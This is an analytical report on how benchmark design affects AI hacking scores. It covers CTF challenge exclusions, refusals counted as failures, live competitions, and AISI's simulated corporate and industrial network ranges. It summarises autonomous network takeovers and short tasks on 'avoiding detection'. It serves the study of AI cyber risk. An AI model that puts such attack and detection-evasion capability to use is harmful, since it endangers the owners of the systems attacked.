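Turtayev and colleagues report a 23-point lead over EnIGMA, 95% to 72%. If EnIGMA's agent solved none of the 15 dropped challenges, the lead on the other 85 was 11 points, and more than half of the published gap came from using different denominators. Turtayev and colleagues also gave their agent five attempts at each challenge, while Wei and colleagues list EnIGMA's test as one without repeated attempts.

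The best agent from Turtayev and colleagues would still rank first of these five on the 85 challenges, because none of the other four could have scored above 88%. The order of the next two is less certain because their possible scores overlap: the *Cyber-Zero* model solved between 69 and 75 of the 85, and EnIGMA's agent solved between 57 and 72.

A rerun of the original test gives a better estimate of how much the smaller set raised the score. Before improving their agent, Turtayev and colleagues tried GPT-4 with the original test's basic method, and it solved 40 of the 85 challenges. The original test also had 40 solved challenges, but the smaller set raised the score from 40% to 47%. On that comparison, the smaller set accounts for about 7 of the 55 points between the original score and the final 95%, and better models and agent design account for the rest. The split is approximate because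 the researchers found that an agent could solve a challenge in one run and fail it in the next.

The denominator had a larger effect on the final agent's score. The agent solved 81 challenges, so dividing by 85 instead of 100 raises its score by 14 points. Turtayev and colleagues also changed their best agent one feature at a time, and no single change moved the score by as much. The largest drop, 12 points, came from replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini.

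A team can use far fewer challenges without introducing the same bias. Wei and colleagues dropped ten challenges and split the remaining 90 into 54 for improving their agent and 36 for testing it. Before making the split, they ran the agent ten times on every challenge and sorted the challenges into five groups by how often it succeeded. They then drew the test set at random from each group, so the 36 should have about the same spread of difficulty as the 90. Scores on the smaller set are less precise, because each challenge is worth 2.8 percentage points.

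### Why a broken challenge should not count as a failure

Turtayev and colleagues' agent found 81 of the 100 flags, so its lowest possible score on the full benchmark is 81%. That score counts every challenge with a missing server as a failure by the agent, although no human or machine could have solved those challenges.

Counting broken challenges as failures also makes scores depend on the date of the test. Suppose an agent can solve 90 of the 100 challenges when all the servers are running. If 12 of those 90 later become impossible because their servers shut down, the same agent will score 78%. A better agent tested after the shutdown could score lower than the old one did before it.

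Dropping the broken challenges avoids those problems, but it leaves open whether the agent would have solved them when they worked. Its score on the original 100 could have been anywhere from 81% to 96%. This uncertainty does not affect its score on the challenges that still worked.

The two vision challenges need different treatment because a person could still solve them, so a text-only agent's failures on them should count. Adding both to the 85 as failures gives the agent 81 out of 87, or 93%. An agent that could see the pictures and solved both would score 83 out of 87, or 95%. Leaving out only the 13 challenges that depended on lost or changed internet material therefore narrows the possible range to 93–95%.

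### One binary exploitation challenge left

Turtayev and colleagues' results by category show which categories the excluded challenges came from. The table below uses this report's category names and, like *Cyber-Zero*, puts picoCTF's "General Skills" challenges under misc.

| Category | Original set | *Cyber-Zero* | Turtayev and colleagues | Solved by their best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| misc | 33 | 31 | 29 | 29 |
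| rev | 27 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| crypto | 19 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| forensics | 15 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| pwn | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| web | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 91 | 85 | 81 |

Pwn lost three of its four challenges, while rev lost one of 27. Pwn also lost more than rev in Lee and colleagues' audit of *NYU CTF Bench*. Both web challenges survived, but two are too few to show that web challenges last longer.

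GPT-4 solved none of the four pwn challenges in the original test. Turtayev and colleagues report a score of 100% for their agent, but that score is based on a single challenge. One solved challenge is not enough to support their description of the category as saturated, meaning so easy that it can't be used to distinguish between good agents.

The change in category mix hardly affects the overall score. Weighting the agent's solve rates by the original category sizes gives 95.2%, compared with the published 95.3%. However, this reweighting uses the result on the one remaining pwn challenge to represent all four in the original set. If the agent had failed that challenge, the published score would have been 94.1% and the reweighted score 91.2%.

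The original GPT-4 results suggest that the dropped challenges were also harder than others in the same categories. If GPT-4 had kept its original solve rate in each category, the new category mix would have raised its score from 40% to only 41.3%. It scored 47% in the rerun on the 85 challenges. GPT-4 may have failed most of the dropped challenges in the original test, or the gap may reflect chance and small differences between the two tests.

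### *Cybench* without MOTP

The 40 challenges that Zhang and colleagues chose for *Cybench* have changed less. The main change is in Inspect Evals, which AISI hosts as a public collection of ready-made tests for AI models. Its maintainers removed MOTP, the HKCert login challenge, on 4 March 2026 because of a concern about the challenge's GPL licence. Their version now has 39 challenges, only one of which is from HKCert.

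Removing one challenge out of 40 can raise or lower a score by at most 2.5 percentage points. The effect is probably much smaller for a strong model. If a model solves 94% of the other 39 challenges, its score would rise by less than 0.2 points if it solved MOTP too.

Inspect Evals names the missing challenge at the top of the page, explains why it was removed, and gives the date and version number in a changelog. It also includes a tool that runs known solutions, so users can check whether the challenges still work before testing a model.

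Other researchers who use the test can still leave that information out. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used the Inspect Evals version to compare recent models and described *Cybench* as having "39 challenges in the full set". A reader who knew the benchmark only from this paper would not realise that one challenge was missing. The mistake matters little here but would matter much more if a third of the challenges were missing.

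Kassianik and colleagues tested each model three times on each of 39 challenges, for 117 runs per model. They stopped most models' runs once they had cost $2.10 and counted unfinished runs as failures. For one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, they report only 114 runs. Its solve rate of 43.9% corresponds to 50 successful runs, or an average of 16.7 solved challenges per round of testing. They give the average as 17.1, which is 43.9% of 39, so they assume that the model would have done equally well on the three missing runs.

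The best model in the main comparison was GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 94% of its runs. The researchers estimate a 95% interval of 87% to 99%, which is far wider than any error that leaving out MOTP could cause. They classed all seven of GPT-5.5's failures as refusals, in which the model or its provider's filter declined the request. GPT-5.5 succeeded in every other run, so *Cybench* is close to saturated for that model.

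It can still distinguish between other models on a limited budget. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 76% of its runs. In an earlier run of that model, raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased its score by 19 points, so the limit may have caused some of its failures.

### When the model declines the challenge

Refusals raise the same problem as broken challenges. A tester can count them as failures or drop them, and the two methods can give very different scores. Kassianik and colleagues counted them as failures. They also retested three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, after OpenAI verified their account for wider access.

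| Model | Successful runs | Refusals | Refusals counted as failures | Refusals dropped | Score in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 9.4% | 100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% | 72.6% |

Sol succeeded in all 11 runs that did not end in a refusal. Excluding refusals would give it a score of 100%, but only on the runs its safety filters allowed. Counting refusals as failures gives 9.4%. Sol scored 87.2% in the later test, so 100% overestimates its ability and 9.4% greatly underestimates it.

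Terra's later score also falls between the two figures, but Luna's is below both. The later test was not a controlled experiment, and Kassianik and colleagues warn that OpenAI may have made other changes between the two dates. The results still show why a low score can be misleading when a model refuses most of the test. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs and scored 0%, which the researchers attribute to its filters, not a lack of skill.

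Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a company that wants to know what a model will do for it under an ordinary account. For the same reason, Kassianik and colleagues counted six runs of another model, MiniMax M3, as failures when its provider had technical problems. The model's score of 76.5% describes the service that a customer gets. Dropping those six runs would raise it to about 81%, which is a better guide to the model's skill.

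### What developers disclose

AI developers often publish hacking scores in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI reported results on 172 CTF challenges from high-school, university and professional competitions. With ten attempts at each challenge, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the university ones and 1% of the professional ones.

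The 172 challenges covered web, rev, pwn and crypto. OpenAI left out forensics and misc, the categories that lose the most challenges when a test cannot use images. The card gives no reason for this and does not list the number of challenges at each level. Without those numbers, a reader cannot combine the three percentages into an overall score or calculate how much missing challenges might have changed it.

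Turtayev and colleagues' agent, using only GPT-4o, solved 79 of their 85 high-school challenges (93%) in five attempts, while OpenAI reported 19% in ten attempts with the same model. Some of the gap probably comes from agent design. OpenAI noted that GPT-4o sometimes printed large files that filled its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, while Turtayev and colleagues cut off long outputs automatically. The challenges may also have differed in difficulty, since "high-school level" covers a wide range. OpenAI did not list its challenges in the card, so readers cannot tell how much each factor contributed. Turtayev and colleagues list every excluded challenge by number, so readers can compare their set with those of other teams.

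Developers also differ in how many attempts they allow. Wei and colleagues compared published tests and found that OpenAI used pass@12 in its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, while Anthropic used pass@30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More attempts can only raise the share of challenges solved at least once, so two developers could run the same challenges and still publish scores that are not comparable.

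Turtayev and colleagues declared InterCode-CTF saturated in December 2024 and advised moving to harder tests, but researchers still use it to test small models that can run on a user's own computer. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) describes the benchmark as containing "approximately one hundred" picoCTF challenges, which could mean the original set of 100 or either of the reduced sets of 91 and 90.

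## Results from live competitions

The organisers of a live competition write challenges for human players, so they have no reason to leave out those that an automated test cannot run. During the event, every server is up, every file is available and nobody has published a solution. An agent that enters therefore faces a nearly complete set of challenges. Comparing its score there with its score on an old benchmark could show how exclusions affect scores, if the two tests are otherwise alike.

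### Five events in the summer of 2025

Lee and colleagues built their system to make this comparison. It registers a single team with the competition and lets several agents play through that account, so the scoreboard shows one extra team instead of six. Each agent sees only its own progress. The system submits the first correct flag that any agent finds for a challenge, then checks the other agents' answers against that flag without contacting the competition again.

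The six combinations of model and agent program that were run on *NYU CTF Bench* also entered five events in July and August 2025. The programs were EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, which divides the work between a planner and an executor. Both tests allowed three attempts at each challenge, at about $3 each.

| Model | Agent program | Live events | *NYU CTF Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
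| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 14.4% |

Every combination of model and agent scored at least twice as high on the benchmark as in the live competitions. The low live scores were not always poor by human standards. At UIUCTF, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA ranked 335th among the 642 teams that solved at least one challenge. SekaiCTF was harder for the agents, and five of the six combinations earned no ranking there.

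When scores are averaged over the two programs, the three models rank in the same order on the benchmark and the live challenges. This is weak evidence that benchmark rankings carry over to live competitions, because the order of three models would match by chance one time in six. The percentages imply 176 live challenges, of which GPT-4.1 solved 26 over its two runs, Gemini 22 and Claude 18. With D-CIPHER alone, Gemini beat GPT-4.1 by one challenge.

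### How much of the gap exclusions could explain

The two averages differ by 8.2 points. Lee and colleagues did not score 20 of the original 200 challenges, which explains at most about 1.4 points of the difference.

A different category mix cannot explain much of the drop either. For the mix alone to bring the average down to the live figure, nearly three quarters of the live challenges would have to be forensics, the agents' weakest category, and the rest crypto, their second weakest. The researchers do not publish the live category counts, but they chose events that covered a range of categories.

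The larger exclusion happened earlier, when Shao and colleagues left out 68% of the challenges they had collected and scored the agents on the other 180. If the full collection was as hard as the live events, exclusions could explain the whole 8-point gap. But the agents would then have solved only about 2.5% of the missing challenges, compared with 14.4% of those they attempted, a ratio of almost six to one. The same agents succeeded about twice as often per attempt on qualifying-round challenges as on the much harder finals. A two-to-one ratio between kept and missing challenges would be more plausible, and it would explain about 5 of the 8 points.

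Contamination could also explain a large part of the gap between benchmark and live results. All the benchmark's challenges date from 2023 or earlier, before the models' training data ended, and many have published solutions. Lee and colleagues reran D-CIPHER with an added instruction not to use any prior knowledge of the assignment. GPT-4.1 and Gemini together solved 35 of 360 challenges (9.7%) with the instruction, down from 49 (13.6%) without it. The same two models, also using D-CIPHER, solved 5.4% of the live challenges, so at face value the instruction removed almost half of the gap.

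Instructing a model not to use remembered solutions is a crude way to remove contamination. Some contamination will remain if the model can't tell a remembered solution from its own reasoning. The model may also hold back general security knowledge that it was free to use. Running the agents with the same instruction in the live events would have helped show whether this happened, because there were no remembered solutions to withhold there, so their absence could not have caused a drop in performance.

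The third possible cause is that the live events were harder. Lee and colleagues compare the live events with the CSAW rounds using weights from the tracking site CTFtime, which calculates them from participation, results and a community vote. The live events averaged 39.6 and the CSAW rounds 31.6, which the researchers consider broadly comparable. UIUCTF and SekaiCTF account for the difference. The other three live events had weights just under 25, close to the CSAW median of 24.8.

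These weights also describe whole competitions, so if builders kept CSAW's easier challenges, excluding the harder ones would make the benchmark easier than its weights suggest. Two competitions with the same weight can therefore produce very different scores if one is complete and the other is missing two thirds of its challenges.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate difficulty from contamination, and they do not estimate the effect of exclusions. Their live results could help measure that effect. Someone could try to package the same 176 challenges as a benchmark, then compare the agents' original live results on the challenges that survive with their results on those that don't. Neither contamination nor a difference between competitions could explain any gap, because both groups would come from the same events and the agents would have faced both before any solutions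 were public.

### Live testing also selects

CTFtime listed 192 online competitions between January and August 2025, and Lee and colleagues used five. To be included, an event had to give programs access to its challenges, cover several categories and run on CTFd, a widely used open-source platform for hosting competitions. Of the 192, 45 ran on CTFd and 74 ran on something else. Lee and colleagues could not identify the platform for the other 73 (38%), even within months of the events, because the servers were gone or access was restricted.

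Requiring CTFd may favour events with standard formats, because an organiser with an unusual format is more likely to need special software. The researchers caution that their results may not apply to attack-defence or on-site competitions, where special hardware and human judges are easiest to provide.

It is also unclear whether they attempted every challenge in the five events. Four had 139 challenges between them, which leaves 37 for the fifth, scriptCTF, whose total they do not give. If they attempted everything, any challenge that needed a picture or a device counted as a failure, whereas a benchmark builder would probably have removed it.

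### An event chosen to suit the agents

The challenges in some live competitions are selected as heavily as those in a benchmark. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe two competitions that Palisade Research, working with Hack The Box, opened to AI teams in March 2025. To make entry easy for AI teams in the first, AI vs. Humans, they used only cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges that an agent could solve on its own machine. They aimed for a difficulty at which their earlier agent would solve about half of the challenges. Four of the seven agents each solved 19 of the 20.

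A week later, some of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, an annual competition with 62 much more varied challenges. Palisade's agent based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, solved five of them (8%), down from 95% in the earlier competition. Petrov and Volkov explain that the agent could not interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required.

That limitation accounts for only part of the drop. About 21 of the 62 challenges at Cyber Apocalypse needed no external machine. Even if all five of the agent's solves came from those, a benchmark that kept only them would have raised its score to at most 24%, far below its 95% at the event chosen for AI teams. These self-contained challenges must have been harder for the agent than the first event's, or of kinds that it handled less well.

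### Scores cut short by the clock

The best agent at Cyber Apocalypse was CAI, made by the Spanish company Alias Robotics. It solved 20 challenges, or 32%. Some challenges had more than one flag, and Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, the company's account of its 2025 season, instead report 30 of 77 flags, or 39%. They say they stopped the agent after three hours of the several-day event.

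| Event in 2025 | Solved by CAI | Time in operation |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 19 of 20 challenges (95%) | 3 hours |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 30 of 77 flags (39%) | 3 hours |
| Dragos, on industrial control systems | 32 of 34 challenges (94%) | 24 of 48 hours |
| Pointer Overflow | 58 challenges (about 73%) | 24 hours, near the end of a 64-day event |
| Neurogrid, for AI teams only | 41 of 45 flags (91%) | About two days |

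Stopping early has the opposite effect to excluding challenges from a benchmark. The challenges CAI never reached count as failures, so its Cyber Apocalypse score is a minimum. Stopping early probably mattered less at Dragos, because the agent had run out of promising challenges after about 20 hours. Of the two challenges it missed, one was not solved by any team.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the challenges CAI could not solve typically needed cultural knowledge, hid their contents to frustrate automated analysis, or had several stages with hidden dependencies. Most challenges like these would run in a container, so a benchmark could include them. The company sells access to the model behind CAI and chose which events to enter, so the reported results may be better than CAI would achieve across a typical season. People could also intervene during a run. *CAI* (2025), an earlier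 description of the agent, calls its entry in AI vs. Humans mostly autonomous, with minimal human supervision.

### A complete set of new challenges

A competition at William & Mary, a US university, provides a cleaner test. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis et al., 2026) tested four AI agents on all 17 challenges that the human teams faced, including some on hardware and finding information from public sources. The challenges were new, and most were similar in difficulty to CSAW's or slightly harder. The best agent, a commercial one running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 (71%) and scored enough points for second place among the human teams.

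Because nobody removed any challenges, the results show what common exclusion rules would have done to that score. No human team solved three of the 17, and neither did any agent. A builder who required a first solve time would have dropped those three, raising the best agent's score to 12 out of 14, or 86%. The agent also solved only two of the five challenges in the "other" category, which covered hardware, coding and public information. Dropping that category instead would give 10 out of 12, or 83%. With both rules, 11 challenges would remain and the agent would score 91%, which is 20 points above its result on the full set. (The researchers' tables disagree about whether one challenge belongs to forensics or "other". These figures follow the table that lists the agents' results.)

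Both rules remove mostly challenges that the agent failed, so for this event they would make a strong agent look better. However, a real benchmark builder would probably keep the coding challenges, and 17 challenges are too few for a precise estimate.

Equipment also affected results. One reverse-engineering challenge was a graphical program that revealed the flag when given the correct password. The best agent used its whole budget trying to open the program on a machine without a display. It solved the challenge after a person told it to read the code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked.

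The agent program had an even larger effect than the exclusion rules. With the same model, Claude Code solved 11 challenges, the program built for *NYU CTF Bench* solved seven and the one built for *Cybench* solved three. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to tools. The two benchmark programs could not maintain an interactive web session and failed both web challenges. The low live scores in the 2025 experiment may therefore also reflect its agent programs, so the whole gap should not be attributed to the challenges.

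### How far newer models have moved

The models that Lee and colleagues tested are now old, so their 6.3% result doesn't indicate what current systems can do. The William & Mary event shows some of the change directly, because the challenges and the agent program stayed the same while the model varied. The commercial agent solved 3 of the 17 challenges with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, and 12 with Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Part of that difference is due to model size.

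By 2026, AI had become a normal part of competitive play. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues followed the 2025–26 season as players and observers for *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026). They report that in the 2026 qualifying round of DiceCTF, a leading international competition, language models solved every pwn challenge except a difficult attack on the Linux kernel. Earlier models were weak at pwn, so benchmarks with few pwn challenges tended to overstate their ability. If the DiceCTF result is typical, that distortion has shrunk. However, the researchers give no count of the challenges and no logs, and the teams included people.

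At Insomni'hack, another competition that season, the winning team used AI and solved 27 of 30 challenges. The three it missed were a file of about 8 GB that the organisers handed out physically, a game on a physical console, and a challenge that required players to deceive the organisers in person. Benchmark builders would probably have left out at least the last two. If they had left out all three, the team would have scored 100% instead of 90%. Macaulay and colleagues do not report whether any other team solved these challenges. The winning team also had people who could play the console game or talk to an organiser, so the three failures cannot be attributed to AI alone.

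## Tests on the kinds of challenge usually dropped

A live competition usually has only a few challenges that need a screen, a device or several machines, too few to measure how well an agent handles them. Some researchers have built tests that consist entirely of such tasks. These are rarely the tasks that benchmark builders dropped, but they show whether agents do worse on that kind of work than on ordinary CTF challenges.

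### Web challenges through a screen

In *HackWorld*, the agent works at a Linux desktop with a browser open at the target website. It receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes. It can use about 20 security tools and is instructed to prefer the versions with a graphical interface. Because a model may misread characters on the screen, the checker accepts a flag that is up to five characters off.

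The researchers tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on 36 web challenges. They also give some of the models' scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a desktop computer.

| Model | Web challenges solved | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 (11.1%) | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 3 (8.3%) | – |
| Gemini Pro | 2 (5.6%) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 (5.6%) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 (2.8%) | 14.9% |
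| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 5.0% |

The other three models, which anyone can download, also solved none. The paper reports Claude 4 Opus's score as 5.6% in one place and 0% in another. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on everyday desktop tasks but failed every web challenge.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also has scores from a command line. Zhuo and colleagues found that it solved 18.2% of *NYU CTF Bench* and 30.0% of *Cybench*, the two projects that supplied most of the web challenges. The *HackWorld* researchers list individual results for a version of their test that put numbered labels on the parts of the screen. That list includes 24 CSAW challenges and eight from *Cybench*. At its command-line rates, the model would have solved about seven of these 32, but it solved three. (The list omits two CSAW challenges, which the published percentages count as failures.)

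Besides the screen, access to source files could also explain the difference. In *Cybench*, agents attempting the MOTP login challenge receive the website's source files, which contain the password. The *HackWorld* prompt mentions only a problem statement and an open web page. All four Claude models failed MOTP in the version with numbered labels. If they had no source files, their puzzle was harder than the one given to the command-line agents.

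The researchers argue that agents could read the screen well enough and failed because they planned badly. Adding numbered labels or a text description of the screen did not reliably raise the scores, and the failure notes mostly describe agents that repeated themselves or ignored clues they had found. But the agents used the screen in all three versions of the test, so comparing the versions cannot show how much using the screen held them back. Measuring that would require testing the same model on the same challenges and files, with and without a command line.

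An agent can sometimes avoid using the screen, as the best agent at William & Mary did by reading a graphical program's code. An agent that scores low when using the screen therefore wouldn't necessarily fail every challenge with a graphical interface.

### Whole machines

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* introduced DeepRed, a test in which an agent attacks a complete virtual machine from another virtual machine on a private network. The researchers ran ten models three times on each of the ten main challenges and allowed up to 60 actions per run.

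The researchers expected few complete solutions, so they gave partial credit. They divided the published solution to each challenge into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first login, and scored each agent by the share it reached. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 35%. Four models scored between 20% and 22%, and the weakest, Nemotron-3 Nano, scored 5%. The agents did best on challenges with a familiar sequence of steps and worst when they had to search widely for something unusual.

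A score of 35% does not mean that the model solved 35% of the challenges. No agent obtained a final flag in the early trials, so the usual scoring, which counts only final flags, would probably have given most or all of them zero. The researchers did not run the same models on an ordinary CTF benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether the models scored low because the challenges used whole machines or because they were weak at hacking in general.

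The choice of models probably contributed. The researchers excluded the most expensive models, those that cost more than $5 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input or $10 per million tokens of output. The limit of 60 actions may also have cut some runs short, since GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 57 on average. But agents made most of their progress in the first 20 actions and then tended to get lost, so more actions might not have helped much.

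### Networks of several machines

AISI tests stronger models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. An agent starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this, whereas the median first solve time in *Cybench* is 52 minutes.

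In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Another range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), but Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. The model got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

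AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and did not complete Cooling Tower.

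Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six could therefore be partly luck. Its first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version improved.

### Short tasks compared with long ones

AISI also gives the same models short, self-contained hacking tasks, which makes a direct comparison possible. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level CTF tasks and in 30% of attempts at The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts at expert tasks, according to Digital Watch, and in 20% to 30% at the range. It had scored 94% on *Cybench*. (Digital Watch gives Mythos Preview 68.6% on the expert tasks, slightly below AISI's earlier figure.)

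The difference is larger for easier CTF tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports a success rate of about 93% for Mythos Preview on practitioner tasks, the level below expert. Anyone judging the model by those tasks would have expected it to complete far more than three attacks in ten.

Part of the difference arises because an agent has to succeed at every step to complete a range. If a range has 32 steps, each with the same independent chance of success, the chance of completing it is the chance of completing one step raised to the 32nd power.

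| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

In this simple model, an agent that gets nine out of ten steps right almost never completes the range, and a small gain in reliability raises the completion rate from 30% to 60%. Real attempts are less regular, because agents recover from some mistakes and get stuck at particular steps.

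Length alone does not explain the difference. AISI's set of short tasks includes six that would take a human expert eight hours or more. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, but failed 4 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones. The range is about twice as long and also requires the agent to move between machines and keep track of what it has found on each.

Rankings also differ between the two kinds of test. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared downloadable models with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers.

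| Downloadable model | Closest match on 70 short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Level with the older Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of the short tasks. On the range, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A benchmark that had dropped every challenge with several machines would have rated the two models as equals. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it is bad at long projects.

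*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern. Irregular worked with OpenAI to test two of OpenAI's models on three sets of tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Ten long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
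| 226 challenges on real products | 15% | 38% |

The long scenarios come from a benchmark that Irregular built because, according to its *CyScenarioBench*, models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to combine them. GPT-6 Astra improved far more on the long scenarios than on the short tasks, so the gap between the two narrowed. Some of that narrowing was inevitable because the model had reached 100% on two of the three kinds of short task.

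GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of the 10 long scenarios and 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once, or about 90% of each. However, it did not solve the long scenarios on every attempt. The resulting difference between the two groups would show up in a benchmark's average success rate but not in its pass@k.

### A network with stronger defences

Results on AISI's hardest range, "Zero Energy", changed abruptly within a single generation of models. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI published its first results in December 2026. The journalist Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. AISI did not count GPT-6 Astra's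 twelfth run, which an infrastructure fault ended early.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A few months earlier, it had achieved the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It had also scored 87.2% on *Cybench* in a July test. Neither its high CTF score nor its success on an easier network was enough to predict this failure.

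Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. A short time limit or a budget of a few dollars, as is common in CTF testing, would have made most of these runs fail.

A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords. This removed part of the task, so their success rate from the intended starting point could be lower. AISI nevertheless describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Larger budgets or better agent programs could improve performance. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside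 the network.

With those limits, the results suggest that the gap between short tasks and simulated networks had largely closed for the leading models by the end of 2026. The results do not extend to networks with human defenders. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders or defensive software. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody responded to alarms, and the testers had to switch off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

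None of these ranges therefore replaces the attack-defence contests that CTF benchmarks leave out, which is why RAND calls for tests with active defenders. RAND also saw one model take advantage of progress another model had made earlier on the same target. Unless testers restore every machine between runs, an earlier model's progress can raise a later model's score.

### Hardware, outside services and human judgement

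Results on hardware are harder to interpret because testers often combine them with other results. Irregular's 226 challenges use current commercial software and hardware, but Irregular does not report how many involve hardware or how many of those GPT-6 Astra solved. The model found a previously unknown flaw in an up-to-date mobile device, but the flaw was in the device's software, so finding it did not require the physical measurements that some CTF hardware challenges demand. The William & Mary results also combine hardware challenges with those on coding and public information.

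Irregular's overall score of 38% is not directly comparable with a CTF score either. A CTF organiser normally knows that each challenge has a solution, but Irregular did not plant any flaws, so some targets may have none that an attacker could use. The difficulty labels are also an unreliable guide to what is hard for models. Irregular assigned them in advance, but GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges and only 30% of the "medium" ones. Neither model solved any in the top level, "elite".

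*HackWorld* includes two InterCode-CTF challenges, numbers 16 and 54, that run on external websites and that Google DeepMind had apparently excluded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each solved Challenge 54 through the screen, in different versions of the test. Turtayev and colleagues' command-line agent had already solved both challenges, so dropping ones like them slightly understates an agent's ability.

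Giving partial credit required judgement, so the DeepRed researchers first had people grade 60 records of agents' runs, with two graders for each record. Grading a record could take several hours at first and just under an hour once the graders knew the challenges. The researchers then tested whether language models could do the grading, with one model summarising each record and another marking the checkpoints.

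The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Human graders averaged 0.78 with each other, and the best pair of models averaged 0.72 with the humans. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance with every grading model, including one that did well with other summaries. An automatic grader's reliability can therefore depend on which model writes the summaries, and readers would not see that from the final score.

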